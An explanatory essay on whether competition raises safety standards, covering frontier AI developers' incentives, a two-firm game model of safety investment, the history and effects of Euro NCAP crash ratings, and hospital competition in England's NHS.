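# Race to the Top: Whether Competition Can Raise Safety Standards in Technology and AI

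## What a race to the top is and when safety pays

A race to the top is competition in which each competitor gains by matching or exceeding the others' safety, so standards rise. In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by spending less on safety than the others, and standards fall. People also use both phrases about wages, taxes and pollution. Applied to safety, they concern how often and how badly a product or plant hurts someone.

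In artificial intelligence (AI), a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, compete to train the most capable general-purpose models. One of them, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, lists a race to the top among its company values, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a market in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic and argues that races to the bottom begin once safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. The two positions are compatible because whether safety is a disadvantage depends on the market, so the useful question is which market conditions make it one.

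### Firms and governments as competitors

The language of races to the top and bottom comes from law. In 1933, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis complained in a dissent that American states competing to register companies were running a race of laxity. In the 1970s, William Cary called that competition a "race for the bottom", while Ralph Winter saw it as a race to the top (Ahdieh, 2012).

The competitors in that debate were governments, which compete for firms by offering them rules. Firms compete for buyers by offering them products. Treating the two kinds of competition as the same is a mistake, because whoever is choosing has different interests in each. Someone who buys a sturdier ladder is safer when they use it. A company that moves its factory to a country with laxer safety laws saves money, while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. Better information about safety should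 therefore help firms that make safer ladders. It may not help a country with strict safety laws, and may even drive business away, unless companies have another reason to stay, such as access to a large market.

### Other reasons why standards rise

Rising standards are weak evidence of a race to the top, since rivals can also raise them together by agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI developers collaborate on safety research to escape a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, analyse when such cooperation would hold in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They point out that companies can stop competing to spend less on safety and still compete in research and development. But a firm may gain by secretly breaking such an agreement, so the parties need trust or monitoring.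 In a race to the top, the safer firm is already better off and would stay safe even if it knew that its rivals would not.

Law produces a third pattern. If a parliament requires smoke alarms in every rented flat, landlords fit them by the deadline, and no landlord attracts tenants by having them. Standards jump to the legal minimum and mostly stay there. Under competition, some firms would probably exceed the minimum first and others would follow at different times.

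It is hard to tell whether firms improved safety because of an accident or because of competition. Suppose a blender injures a child and every manufacturer adds a lid lock within a month. The firms may seem to be copying one another when each is only reacting to the news. It helps to know whether the leading firm acted before the accident, and whether it then took sales, staff or funding from slower rivals. The causes can also overlap, because an accident may make buyers care about lid safety and so give manufacturers a reason to compete on it.

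### What makes safety pay

Visible safety is safety that buyers, insurers or regulators can check before they choose. For example, a hygiene grade in a restaurant window tells diners about a kitchen they can't see. Askell and colleagues summarise the standard economic argument that if companies and customers both know how safe a product is, and customers prefer safer products, then customers will refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them. Without that knowledge, companies have a reason to spend too little on safety. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expected buyers of complex machine-learning systems to be in much the same position. The companies themselves may misjudge their systems, since neural networks are hard to interpret. Customers could wait and count the failures after release, but that would be too late to avoid an irreversible one.

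External harm is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake caliper fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles in 2018. The fault could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Showing buyers how good the brakes are solves only part of this problem, because a fully informed buyer will pay for his own safety but probably pay less for a stranger's. The gap is wider when the buyer runs no risk at all. For example, biased software for pre-trial risk assessment is more likely to harm the accused than the people who bought it.

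A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain from reaching the market, or a capability, before rivals. People join the messaging app that their friends already use, so a second app has to be much better to win them over. Askell and colleagues list other sources of this advantage, including patents, trade secrets, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Safety work takes time, and the larger the advantage is, the more a developer stands to lose by taking that time.

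The size of the advantage from being first in AI is disputed. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until regulations settle. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, so they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the advantage is at least moderate. Even without a finishing line, companies that want to stay ahead of one another year after year have reason to hurry.

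Firms have a shared reputation when an accident at one firm reduces its rivals' sales, lowers trust in them or brings them more regulation. Shoppers who hear that one farm's spinach made people ill may stop buying any spinach, including spinach from farms with spotless records. A legislature may also respond to one company's failure with burdensome rules for the whole industry.

### How a safer firm can pull its rivals up

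The most direct way safety can pay is by attracting customers. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, Perrigo quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, on its central bet that "a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, losing customers will be enough to persuade rivals to make their own technology safer, even if they have no moral concern for safety.

Firms also compete for staff, so handling risk carelessly can hurt them if skilled people leave over it. Anthropic began this way when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues. Seven more OpenAI staff joined them soon after the new company started. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said he left partly because OpenAI's leaders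 were not taking the safe development of the technology seriously. Losing that many people presumably hurt OpenAI, but it also created another competitor, and some of the critics whom Perrigo cites say that Anthropic's own frontier models add to the dangerous competitive pressure.

Investors may share the founders' worries, or may only want to avoid owning a company that is about to lose a lawsuit. Some of Anthropic's earliest money came from backers connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its board to weigh a public mission against returns to shareholders. But investors can also press a company to compromise on safety. In 2024, Amodei expected that training a frontier model would cost about $1 billion that year and roughly $10 billion a generation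 later, and Perrigo wondered what concessions investors might demand for such sums.

An insurer can reward safety that customers never see. A household insurer gives a discount for a burglar alarm, and an industrial insurer can send an engineer to inspect a boiler before setting the premium. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant suggested that AI developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police each other. That would be more cooperation than race, although the mutual could still charge its safer members less. Insurance has limits, because, as Askell and colleagues note, some AI harms could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

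Finally, regulators who do not know what is feasible can look at what the most careful firm already does and make it the legal minimum for every firm. Amodei hopes Anthropic's voluntary safety policy will lead to this outcome. The leading firm also gains commercially, because its rivals must then pay for safety measures it has already bought. Some critics therefore see Anthropic's calls for regulation as an attempt by big firms to capture the regulator, a charge Amodei flatly rejects. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, raised a more basic objection. He told Perrigo that voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments must now build the rules around them.

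### A two-firm illustration

A small game shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real industry. Two firms sell similar products, and each earns 10 before safety comes into it. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to be safe or careless. The result depends on five quantities:

- *c* is the cost of safety: testing, research, and any performance the firm gives up, as when the maker of a self-driving car limits its speed.
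- *l* is what a careless firm itself pays for the harm it does, for instance in damages or fines.
- *g* is the sales that a safe firm wins from a careless rival because its safety is visible.
- *f* is the sales that a safe firm loses to a careless rival because safety takes time.
- *r* is the loss that each careless firm inflicts on its rival through shared reputation.

One firm's gain in sales is the other's loss. If both make the same choice, neither wins sales from the other, so *g* and *f* drop out. The last two columns of the table use *c* = 3, *l* = 1 and *r* = 5.

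| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm earns | If g = 6, f = 1 | If g = 2, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 10 − c | 7 | 7 |
| Safe | Careless | 10 − c + g − f − r | 7 | 0 |
| Careless | Safe | 10 − l − g + f | 4 | 11 |
| Careless | Careless | 10 − l − r | 4 | 4 |

Take a firm whose rival is safe. It earns 10 − c by being safe and 10 − l − g + f by being careless, and the first sum is larger when g + l is larger than c + f. Now let the rival be careless. The firm earns 10 − c + g − f − r if safe and 10 − l − r if careless. The loss *r* appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves the same comparison. Safety is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, exactly when

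**g + l > c + f**

Safety pays for a firm when the sales it gains from visible safety, plus the money it saves by preventing harm it would have had to pay for itself, exceed the cost of safety plus the sales lost to delay.

With g = 6 and f = 1, the left side is 7 and the right side is 4. Both firms choose safety and earn 7 each, and a firm that turned careless alone would earn only 4. This is a simple example of a race to the top. With g = 2 and f = 4, the left side is 3 and the right side is 7. A careless firm facing a safe one earns 11, while the safe one earns nothing. Both firms therefore choose to be careless and earn 4 each, even though they would earn 7 each if both chose safety.

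Game theorists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Amodei compared one of his own decisions to this dilemma. Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for further safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo judges that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told the CFR audience that the delay of roughly six months had "real commercial consequences", which correspond to a large *f* in the game. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry until the dilemma disappeared. In the game, that would mean raising *g* or *l*, or lowering *c* or *f*, until the inequality reversed.

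Shared reputation alone gives neither firm a reason to be careful. The loss *r* cancels out of each firm's choice because a careless firm inflicts it on its rival and suffers it only through what the rival does. But *r* helps determine whether the firms would both be better off if both were safe, which is true when l + r exceeds c, as it does in the table (6 against 3). If *r* were zero in the second market, two careless firms would earn 9 each, more than the 7 they would earn by being safe, and neither would have a commercial reason to want a stricter rule. An industry in which one firm's accident hurts all has a motive to bind itself, or to ask the government to do so, but each firm still does better by letting the others take precautions.

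The game also shows the effect of competition. A firm with no rival, whose buyers had nowhere else to go, would weigh only *l* against *c*. A rival adds *g* to the case for safety and *f* to the case against it, so competition encourages safety when *g* is larger than *f* and discourages it when *g* is smaller. If *l* were 4 in the second market, a lone firm would be safe, since *c* is only 3. With a rival, *l* + *g* is 6 and *c* + *f* is 7, so both firms would be careless. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company certain of arriving first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile, and that competitive pressure can then reduce that investment.

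Real firms choose among degrees of safety, so they must decide whether each further improvement is worthwhile. As improvements become more expensive and buyers care less about each one, even a race to the top stops once the next improvement no longer pays. Real firms also compete repeatedly, so they can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one. Askell and colleagues therefore think that single-round games tend to be too pessimistic. In the table, falling behind also costs a firm exactly as much as getting ahead would earn it. If falling behind costs more, a firm may find safety worthwhile only when it is confident that its rival will be safe too, and trust between the firms starts to matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) briefly surveys several of the fuller models that economists have built of racing in AI.

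### Harm that no firm counts

The break-even condition does not include harm to outsiders. If a careless product does 100 worth of damage to bystanders and the firm pays 1 of it, *l* is 1. If the damage is 100,000 and the firm still pays 1, *l* is still 1, and the table is the same in both cases. Harm to outsiders affects the firms' choice only to the extent that a court, a regulator or an insurer adds it to *l*, or buyers care enough about strangers to add it to *g*. This is also true in the first market, where firms compete over the safety that their customers can see and want, and bystanders benefit to the extent that the same measures happen to protect them.

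Law can change the result in the second market in two ways. Liability that raised *l* above 5 would make safety the better choice for both firms. A properly enforced minimum standard would remove the careless option and leave each firm with 7. Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that drug companies, which also profit from speed, generally do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market have together raised minimum safety standards to a level that most people accept.

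They doubted in 2019 that the same forces were as strong in AI. Damage such as a general loss of trust in online information is too diffuse to attribute to one company, and future generations cannot sue. Even where a court can identify the company and the victims, it cannot collect more than the company can pay, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing more.

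## Car crash ratings: makers compete for stars

For decades, car makers said that safety does not sell, and they usually cited Ford's campaign for its 1956 models as evidence. Ford fitted stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under the driver's weight, and a mirror less likely to throw broken glass. Buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard, which Ford supplied at cost. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety, which no car maker had done before.

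Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, advertised speed and styling, and pulled ahead at the end of 1955. In late January Ford's managers told their publicists to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many in the industry drew the lesson "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

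The sales record gives that lesson little support. Ford's share of new US car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford gained share even though its car looked much like the previous year's and Chevrolet had restyled its own. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding, more than had ordered any earlier option in its first year. More than one in ten ordered belts, and Ford could not get enough buckles. Its suppliers had been making about 50 a month for aircraft and now had to make 1,000 a day.

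Ronan concludes that safety was very marketable, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Ford sold the options at cost, so their popularity does not show that buyers would have paid enough for Ford to profit. Only 14% of Ford buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car. In 1957, after Ford went back to advertising style and performance, its share rose again, to 30.4%. The campaign probably did not hurt Ford, but one model year is not enough to show how much it helped.

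Ford's campaign did influence GM, which had said it would not offer seat belts but was offering them as an option by late autumn 1955. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose account Ronan retells, GM also wanted the campaign stopped. Its executives complained to Ford that talk of collisions would put people off driving and hurt sales of every make. If Nader is right, the carmakers' shared reputation worked against safety here, because a firm that advertised safety features reminded every firm's customers of the danger.

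Buyers in 1956 also had no good way to check whether a seat belt would hold. Consumers Union, an American product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands that year and found that 26 failed minimum standards, with faults including broken buckles and torn stitching. Car makers themselves offered some of the failed belts as options. A buyer looking at two belts in a shop could not tell a careful maker's safety claims from a careless one's.

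### Published crash tests

The US government began to fill this gap in 1979, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) launched the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and published the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, added its own crash ratings in the 1990s. Insurers pay for many of the injuries that cars cause, so they had an interest in helping buyers choose safer cars.

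Europe followed with Euro NCAP, which governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups set up together. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) explains that until then, European law required only one full-scale crash test, meant to stop the steering column being driven into the driver. Authorities did not publish the results. Shoppers could compare two cars' fuel consumption but had no such figure for crash safety.

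Hobbs and McDonough's *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* describes how the programme worked. Testers usually bought cars anonymously from ordinary dealers so that makers could not prepare a special one. In the frontal test, 40% of the car's width hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, roughly simulating a collision with a similar oncoming car. In the side test, a 950 kg trolley struck the driver's door at 50 km/h. Most of the score came from sensors in the dummies, and inspectors deducted points for hazards that the dummies' readings did not capture. The testers then converted the points into a star rating, which at first had a maximum of four stars.

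The first results, for seven small cars, came out in February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars, four other cars earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one. Euro NCAP (1997) reported that the impact had pushed the Rover's front pillar back by 488 mm on the driver's side and split the door apart. The Independent reported that Rover and the British manufacturers' association objected that the test speed of 40 miles per hour was too fast, since the coming official test would use 35.

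Some makers even said that no car could earn four stars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) recalls that the Volvo S40 did so five months later. It was the only one of 13 family cars in the second round to earn four stars. Five months is too short to design a car, so Volvo must have done most of the work before the first results appeared. It could now get public credit for that work.

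Bad publicity from crash tests may only have hastened the end of the Rover 100. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* says that Rover withdrew the car because the results put so many people off, and production did end in December 1997, according to the model history at Honest John, a motoring site. But the car was an old design, and Rover had cancelled its planned replacement ten years earlier.

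The other makers' response is better evidence of a race to the top. Hobbs and McDonough, who helped to build the programme, wrote that many manufacturers privately described four stars as a design requirement for new models. Some paid for tests of their own cars and asked for the results in time for the launch. Euro NCAP had also begun to test cars with only the safety equipment that was standard across the European Union, and many makers made optional equipment standard. In 2001, after the maximum had risen to five stars, the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn all five. Euro NCAP (2020) reported that by 2019 about 75% of the cars it tested were earning the top score.

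### Stars and injuries on the road

A car that does well in laboratory tests could still protect people poorly on the road, so researchers have compared star ratings with injuries in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of two-car collisions from January 1994 to March 2000. For each star rating, they counted the crashes in which the driver of the rated car was severely or fatally injured, and divided by the number in which the other driver was. For three-star cars, the counts were 127 and 208, a relative risk of 0.61. Because both cars are in the same collision, a difference in how fast people drive affects both counts.

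| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Average weight of rated car | Relative risk | Relative risk with weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 1,227 | 1,332 kg | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 1,260 kg | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 1,450 kg | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 1,362 kg | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none. Part of that gap comes from weight. The three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars, and a heavier car protects its driver better in a collision, whatever its design. In the last column, which removes the effect of weight, the risk is 16% lower for three-star cars than for two-star cars, and 21% lower for four-star cars. These are still large differences between cars on sale at the same time, though the four-star figure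 is based on only 59 crashes. The risk of minor injury did not clearly differ by star rating.

Later Swedish research reached a similar conclusion with far more data. In a 2019 conference paper, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed police reports of about 202,000 two-car crashes and hospital records of about 58,000 injured people. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury (±4 points), a 40% lower risk of death (±16 points) and a 42% lower risk of permanent impairment.

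American evidence is similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports that the risk of death and injury in head-on crashes is 46% lower in cars it rates good than in cars it rates poor. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* describes an earlier study of head-on collisions between 1978 and 1992, which also found that drivers of highly rated cars were less likely to die. The European Commission cites an NHTSA estimate that the chance of a life-threatening injury fell by about a third after the US programme began. That estimate deserves less weight because it comes from the crash tests themselves, in which makers had a strong incentive to improve their results.

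All these comparisons show that cars with more stars are, on average, safer in a crash, but not that the ratings made them safer. Lie and Tingvall note that a manufacturer with high safety standards will tend to do well in the tests and would have built good cars anyway. Measuring the effect of the ratings would require a comparison with a similar market without published ratings.

Differences between buyers also make it harder to isolate the car's effect. People who choose a five-star car may be more cautious, and cautious people have fewer and slower crashes. Comparing the two drivers in the same collision removes most of that problem, but someone who reads crash ratings may also be more likely to wear a seat belt. In police data, the belt's protection would then look like the car's. Lie and Tingvall thought this was an unlikely source of error in Sweden.

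The effect of the ratings is hardest to separate from that of the law. New European rules on frontal and side impacts took effect in October 1998, 20 months after the first star ratings, and drew on the same research. The programme's supporters divide the credit inconsistently. In 2017, Global NCAP, an umbrella body for crash-rating programmes, announced that Euro NCAP's tests had helped to save more than 78,000 lives. A year later, its secretary general wrote in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives* (Ward, 2018) that the 1998 rules had halved deaths among vehicle occupants. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) credits the law and the ratings jointly, and the totals probably don't allow a more precise division.

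The best evidence that ratings had an effect separate from regulation comes from safety features that the law did not require. In the late 1990s, some makers introduced airbags that protect the head in a side impact. The ordinary side test could not measure their benefit, because the dummy's head seldom hit anything, and Europe had no suitable alternative. Euro NCAP adapted an American test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, and makers of cars with the new airbags could then earn extra points. The Laguna's fifth star depended on that test. Euro NCAP also began reporting on persistent seat-belt reminders in 2002, and by 2004 they were becoming common, because fitting one was an effective way to improve a score. This account comes from van Ratingen and colleagues, several of whom worked for Euro NCAP or its member organisations, but the timing is hard to explain by regulation.

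### Makers improve what the testers measure

Euro NCAP's testers seated every dummy the same way, so in a frontal crash the knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers removed the hazards from those areas, but real people sit differently, and their knees could still strike hard structures elsewhere, often around the steering column. The testers responded by inspecting the whole dashboard and deducting points for anything dangerous. Makers disputed the deductions, and in 2007 Euro NCAP added a procedure that let them prove the rest of the dashboard was safe. Hobbs and McDonough suspected a similar problem in the side test, where some cars seemed to contain parts that pushed the dummy's pelvis aside to reduce the load on its chest, which might not work for a person.

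The clearest American example began in 2012, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced its small-overlap test. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier, as when a car clips a tree. The main crush zones lie further in, so many cars that had done well in earlier tests did badly. Makers strengthened the passenger compartment and added structures to carry the force around it. In 2016 the Institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year.

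This limits what the ratings achieved, but it hardly makes them a failure. Every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger, so if a maker was going to strengthen only one side, the driver's side was the right choice. The passenger was no worse off than before the test existed. A test would do harm if makers raised their scores by reducing protection in other crashes. Some critics expected Euro NCAP to have this effect, because cars built for a severe crash might be too stiff in a mild one. Lie and Tingvall looked for such an effect and found none, although their method could not cover very gentle impacts.

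Makers can also gain from a star rating while selling cars without the safety equipment that earned it. In The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle*, reporters asked seven Renault dealers about the cheapest version of the Modus, which lacked the curtain airbags of the version that had earned five stars. Six of the dealers called it a five-star car. Adrian Hobbs, then head of Euro NCAP, admitted the problem but said that if he insisted on a change, "we'd lose the publicity". Euro NCAP needs manufacturers to advertise its stars because few people would otherwise see them, which gives it a reason to be lenient with those manufacturers.

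Scoring rules can also leave gaps. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* reports that the car's seat failed during a crash test. The car kept its four stars because it had scored well elsewhere, and Euro NCAP said it would review the rule. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a 2026 paper for the organisation by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, argues that further progress requires tests that reflect the variety of real occupants and check that safety systems work reliably. Carmakers would find it harder to satisfy these wider tests with a few targeted improvements.

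By 2007, so many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the score no longer helped buyers much, and newspapers were losing interest. Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single, harder one in 2009 and has kept raising the requirements since. Without those revisions, makers would have had little reason to go beyond the old five-star level.

### The people outside the car

A frontal crash rating also leaves out most of the effect of a car's weight. Hitting the barrier is like hitting a car of the same weight, so Euro NCAP compares cars only within a size class. Hobbs told The Independent that many consumers did not understand this. Buyers choosing between a five-star small car and a five-star SUV may think them equally safe, or may buy the SUV because they rightly suspect that its extra weight will protect them better.

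When two cars collide head-on, extra weight in one protects its driver but makes the crash worse for the other driver. Each car's speed changes in proportion to the other car's share of their combined weight, so the lighter car's speed changes more. If a 2,000 kg car and a 1,000 kg car approach each other at a combined 90 km/h, the heavy car's speed changes by 30 km/h and the light car's by 60 km/h. Lie and Tingvall estimated that a driver's risk of injury fell by about 7% for every 100 kg the car weighed above the average, and rose by about 7% for every 100 kg below it.

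Two economic studies estimated the harm that larger vehicles do to other people. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes occur involving other people. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50%, holding the weight of the person's own car constant. Drivers of heavier vehicles may also behave differently, which is one reason Anderson and Auffhammer checked their result with three methods.

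Heavier cars protect their occupants partly by increasing the danger to people in other cars. As with exhaust fumes, which California limited by law, the people harmed have no say in the purchase. Competition over weight can still look like a race to the top to buyers and makers, because each buyer gets a safer car, makers profit by supplying it, and every heavier vehicle on the road gives the next buyer another reason to choose one.

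Publishing a score is not enough when the buyer is not the one at risk. Euro NCAP has tested how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian since its first round in 1997, but for years makers did little about the results. Chapman reported that eleven of twelve cars in a later batch earned at least four stars out of five for protecting occupants, but Hobbs called the pedestrian results "pretty dismal". By the time of the European Commission's review, fewer than 7% of tested cars had earned three stars for pedestrian protection and only one, the Citroën C6, had earned four. Its bonnet sprang up on impact to cushion the pedestrian's head.

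The 2009 overhaul made pedestrian protection part of the same overall rating as occupant protection, and a car that did badly in any one area could no longer earn the top score. Buyers who wanted five stars for their own families now also paid for a safer bonnet, whether or not they cared about it. Pedestrian scores improved noticeably afterwards, but a European regulation on pedestrian protection also dates from 2009, so the law may again explain part of the improvement.

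Better scores do seem to help pedestrians. Using German accident records from 2009 to 2011, Pastor estimated that an injured pedestrian had a 0.58% chance of dying if the car had scored 5 points in the pedestrian tests and 0.37% if it had scored 22. Since 2020, Euro NCAP has also tried to protect other motorists. Its frontal test now uses a moving barrier, and testers use the damage to the barrier to judge how dangerous the car would be to one it hit.

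In the break-even condition, the ratings mainly raised *g*, the sales a firm wins through visible safety. Ford had only its own claims to win such sales with in 1956, while Volvo in 1997 had a score from independent testers that its rivals lacked. The ratings probably also kept *f*, the sales lost to delay, fairly small, because a maker could pay for a test in time for a new model's launch. They barely changed *l*, because a bad score loses a maker customers but does not make it pay for anyone's injuries. For pedestrian safety, even *g* stayed close to zero until Euro NCAP made protecting pedestrians a condition of the stars that buyers wanted for their own safety.

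## Hospitals: competition on quality when prices are fixed

Hospital patients, unlike pedestrians hit by a car, bear the risks of a service they choose. They have good reason to want safe care, but few can judge how safe it is. The National Health Service (NHS) in England, which treats patients free of charge, has tried competition between hospitals twice. In the 1990s hospitals competed on both price and quality. From 2006 the government set the prices and patients could choose their hospital. Economists judged both periods mainly by the death rate after heart attacks, and got opposite results.

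The 1990s version, the "internal market", began in 1991, and hospitals competed for bulk contracts to treat NHS patients. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used this reversal to compare hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few as the policy changed. The 2003 working-paper version counted rivals within a 30-minute drive. A hospital in a poor or sickly town would have a high death rate in every year, so a difference between the two groups that appears only while the policy is in force is more likely to come from competition.

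Where competition was stronger, more heart attack patients died, although waiting times fell. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare reported that the decline in quality more than offset a 7% gain from better technology. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals facing competition had cut back on quality that nobody measured. Waiting times were easy to measure, but buyers had few ways to compare how well hospitals treated the people they admitted.

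The rise in deaths is better established than this explanation for it. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, describe a near consensus that the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change, and earlier studies disagree about whether competition even lowered prices.

### How a fixed price changes the incentives

In 2004 and 2005 the government introduced a national price list under which hospitals earned a set amount for each case. On 1 January 2006, every patient in England who needed planned care gained the right to choose where to have it. A new booking system displayed waiting times, and a public website gave infection and death rates. Most patients chose with their general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who refers them to hospital. A patient may need only one hip operation, but the GP sees many people come back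 from the same surgeons and can use that experience to advise other patients.

Suppose the fixed price of a hip replacement is £5,000 and each additional operation costs the hospital £4,000. The hospital then earns £1,000 on each extra patient. If better infection control costs £60,000 a year, it more than pays for itself when it attracts more than 60 extra patients a year. The hospital cannot attract them with a discount, so it has to offer better care, shorter waits or something else that patients and GPs notice. In the break-even condition, *g* is the number of extra patients multiplied by the £1,000 margin on each.

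If hospitals instead set their own prices, and the buyer sees the price and the waiting list but not the infections, a hospital that spends £60,000 on infection control must charge more or lose money. A rival that spends nothing on it can undercut that hospital and win the contract. The cost of safety, *c*, is the same as before, but *g* has fallen to zero because the buyer cannot see the reduction in infections.

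Fixing the price is not enough by itself to make hospitals compete on quality. If one more hip replacement costs £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on every patient its good reputation attracts. *g* is then negative, and the hospital would save money by being a little worse than its neighbours.

NHS hospitals are public bodies with no shareholders, but their managers still had reasons to care about the margin. The government gave more independence to hospitals that performed well and ran a surplus, and it had removed senior managers at some that did badly.

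### Heart attack deaths after 2006

The reform took effect across England at once, so no region could serve as an unaffected comparison. Cooper and colleagues instead compared areas with more and less hospital competition, because the right to choose means little to patients with only one hospital within reach. For each GP practice, they calculated how far its patients normally travelled for planned operations, then measured how evenly the hospitals within that distance divided the work. If competition improved care, death rates should have fallen equally fast everywhere until mid-2006, then faster in areas with more competition.

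Heart attack deaths were a useful measure of quality partly because hospitals were competing for planned operations and not for emergencies. Heart attack patients generally go to the nearest hospital, so hospitals have little chance to avoid the sickest ones, and a good hospital does not attract an unusual mix of cases. Deaths are also common enough to compare. In 2008, 11.7% of emergency heart attack patients died within 30 days, against 0.2% of patients having a planned hip replacement.

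The study covered about 433,000 heart attack patients at 227 hospital sites between 2002 and 2008. Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas, after allowing for differences between patients. Afterwards they fell faster where there was more competition. Going from two equally large hospitals to four made the death rate fall faster by 0.39 percentage points a year, compared with an average death rate of 13.8% over the whole period. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the reform prevented about 300 heart attack deaths a year.

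This estimate rests on the difference between areas, not on any obvious acceleration nationally. The national death rate fell at roughly the same pace from 2002 to 2005 (15.6% to 14.0%) as from 2006 to 2008 (13.1% to 12.0%). The figure of 300 depends on the assumption that, without the reform, competitive areas would have followed the slower path of uncompetitive ones. When Cooper and colleagues estimated each year separately, the results were less precise and only the 2007 change was statistically significant.

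Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, also compared trends before and after the reform. Ten economists, including all three of them, summarise an earlier version in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)* (Bloom, Cooper and colleagues). According to that summary, more competition was associated with shorter stays and lower overall hospital mortality, even with heart attacks excluded. Hospitals with lower death rates and shorter waits also began to draw patients from further away, as they should if better quality was attracting patients.

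### The dispute over the 2006 results

Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues rejected the findings of Cooper and colleagues in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives* (The Lancet, 2011). Their main objection, which Seddon quotes in *The Whitehall Effect*, was that nobody had explained how choosing a hospital for a planned operation could affect deaths from heart attacks. They thought the Cooper study showed at best that people may be more likely to survive if their GP is close to a hospital or has many hospitals in the area.

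The economists attribute the effect to better management. A hospital at risk of losing hip patients may audit its doctors' results, buy better equipment and replace weak managers, which also helps heart attack patients. In a separate study, Bloom, Propper and two co-authors interviewed hospital managers and scored how well each hospital was run. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a heart attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower. To test whether competition caused better management, they used the fact that British governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, because closures lose votes. Those areas therefore keep more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how good the hospitals are. More competition was still associated with better management.

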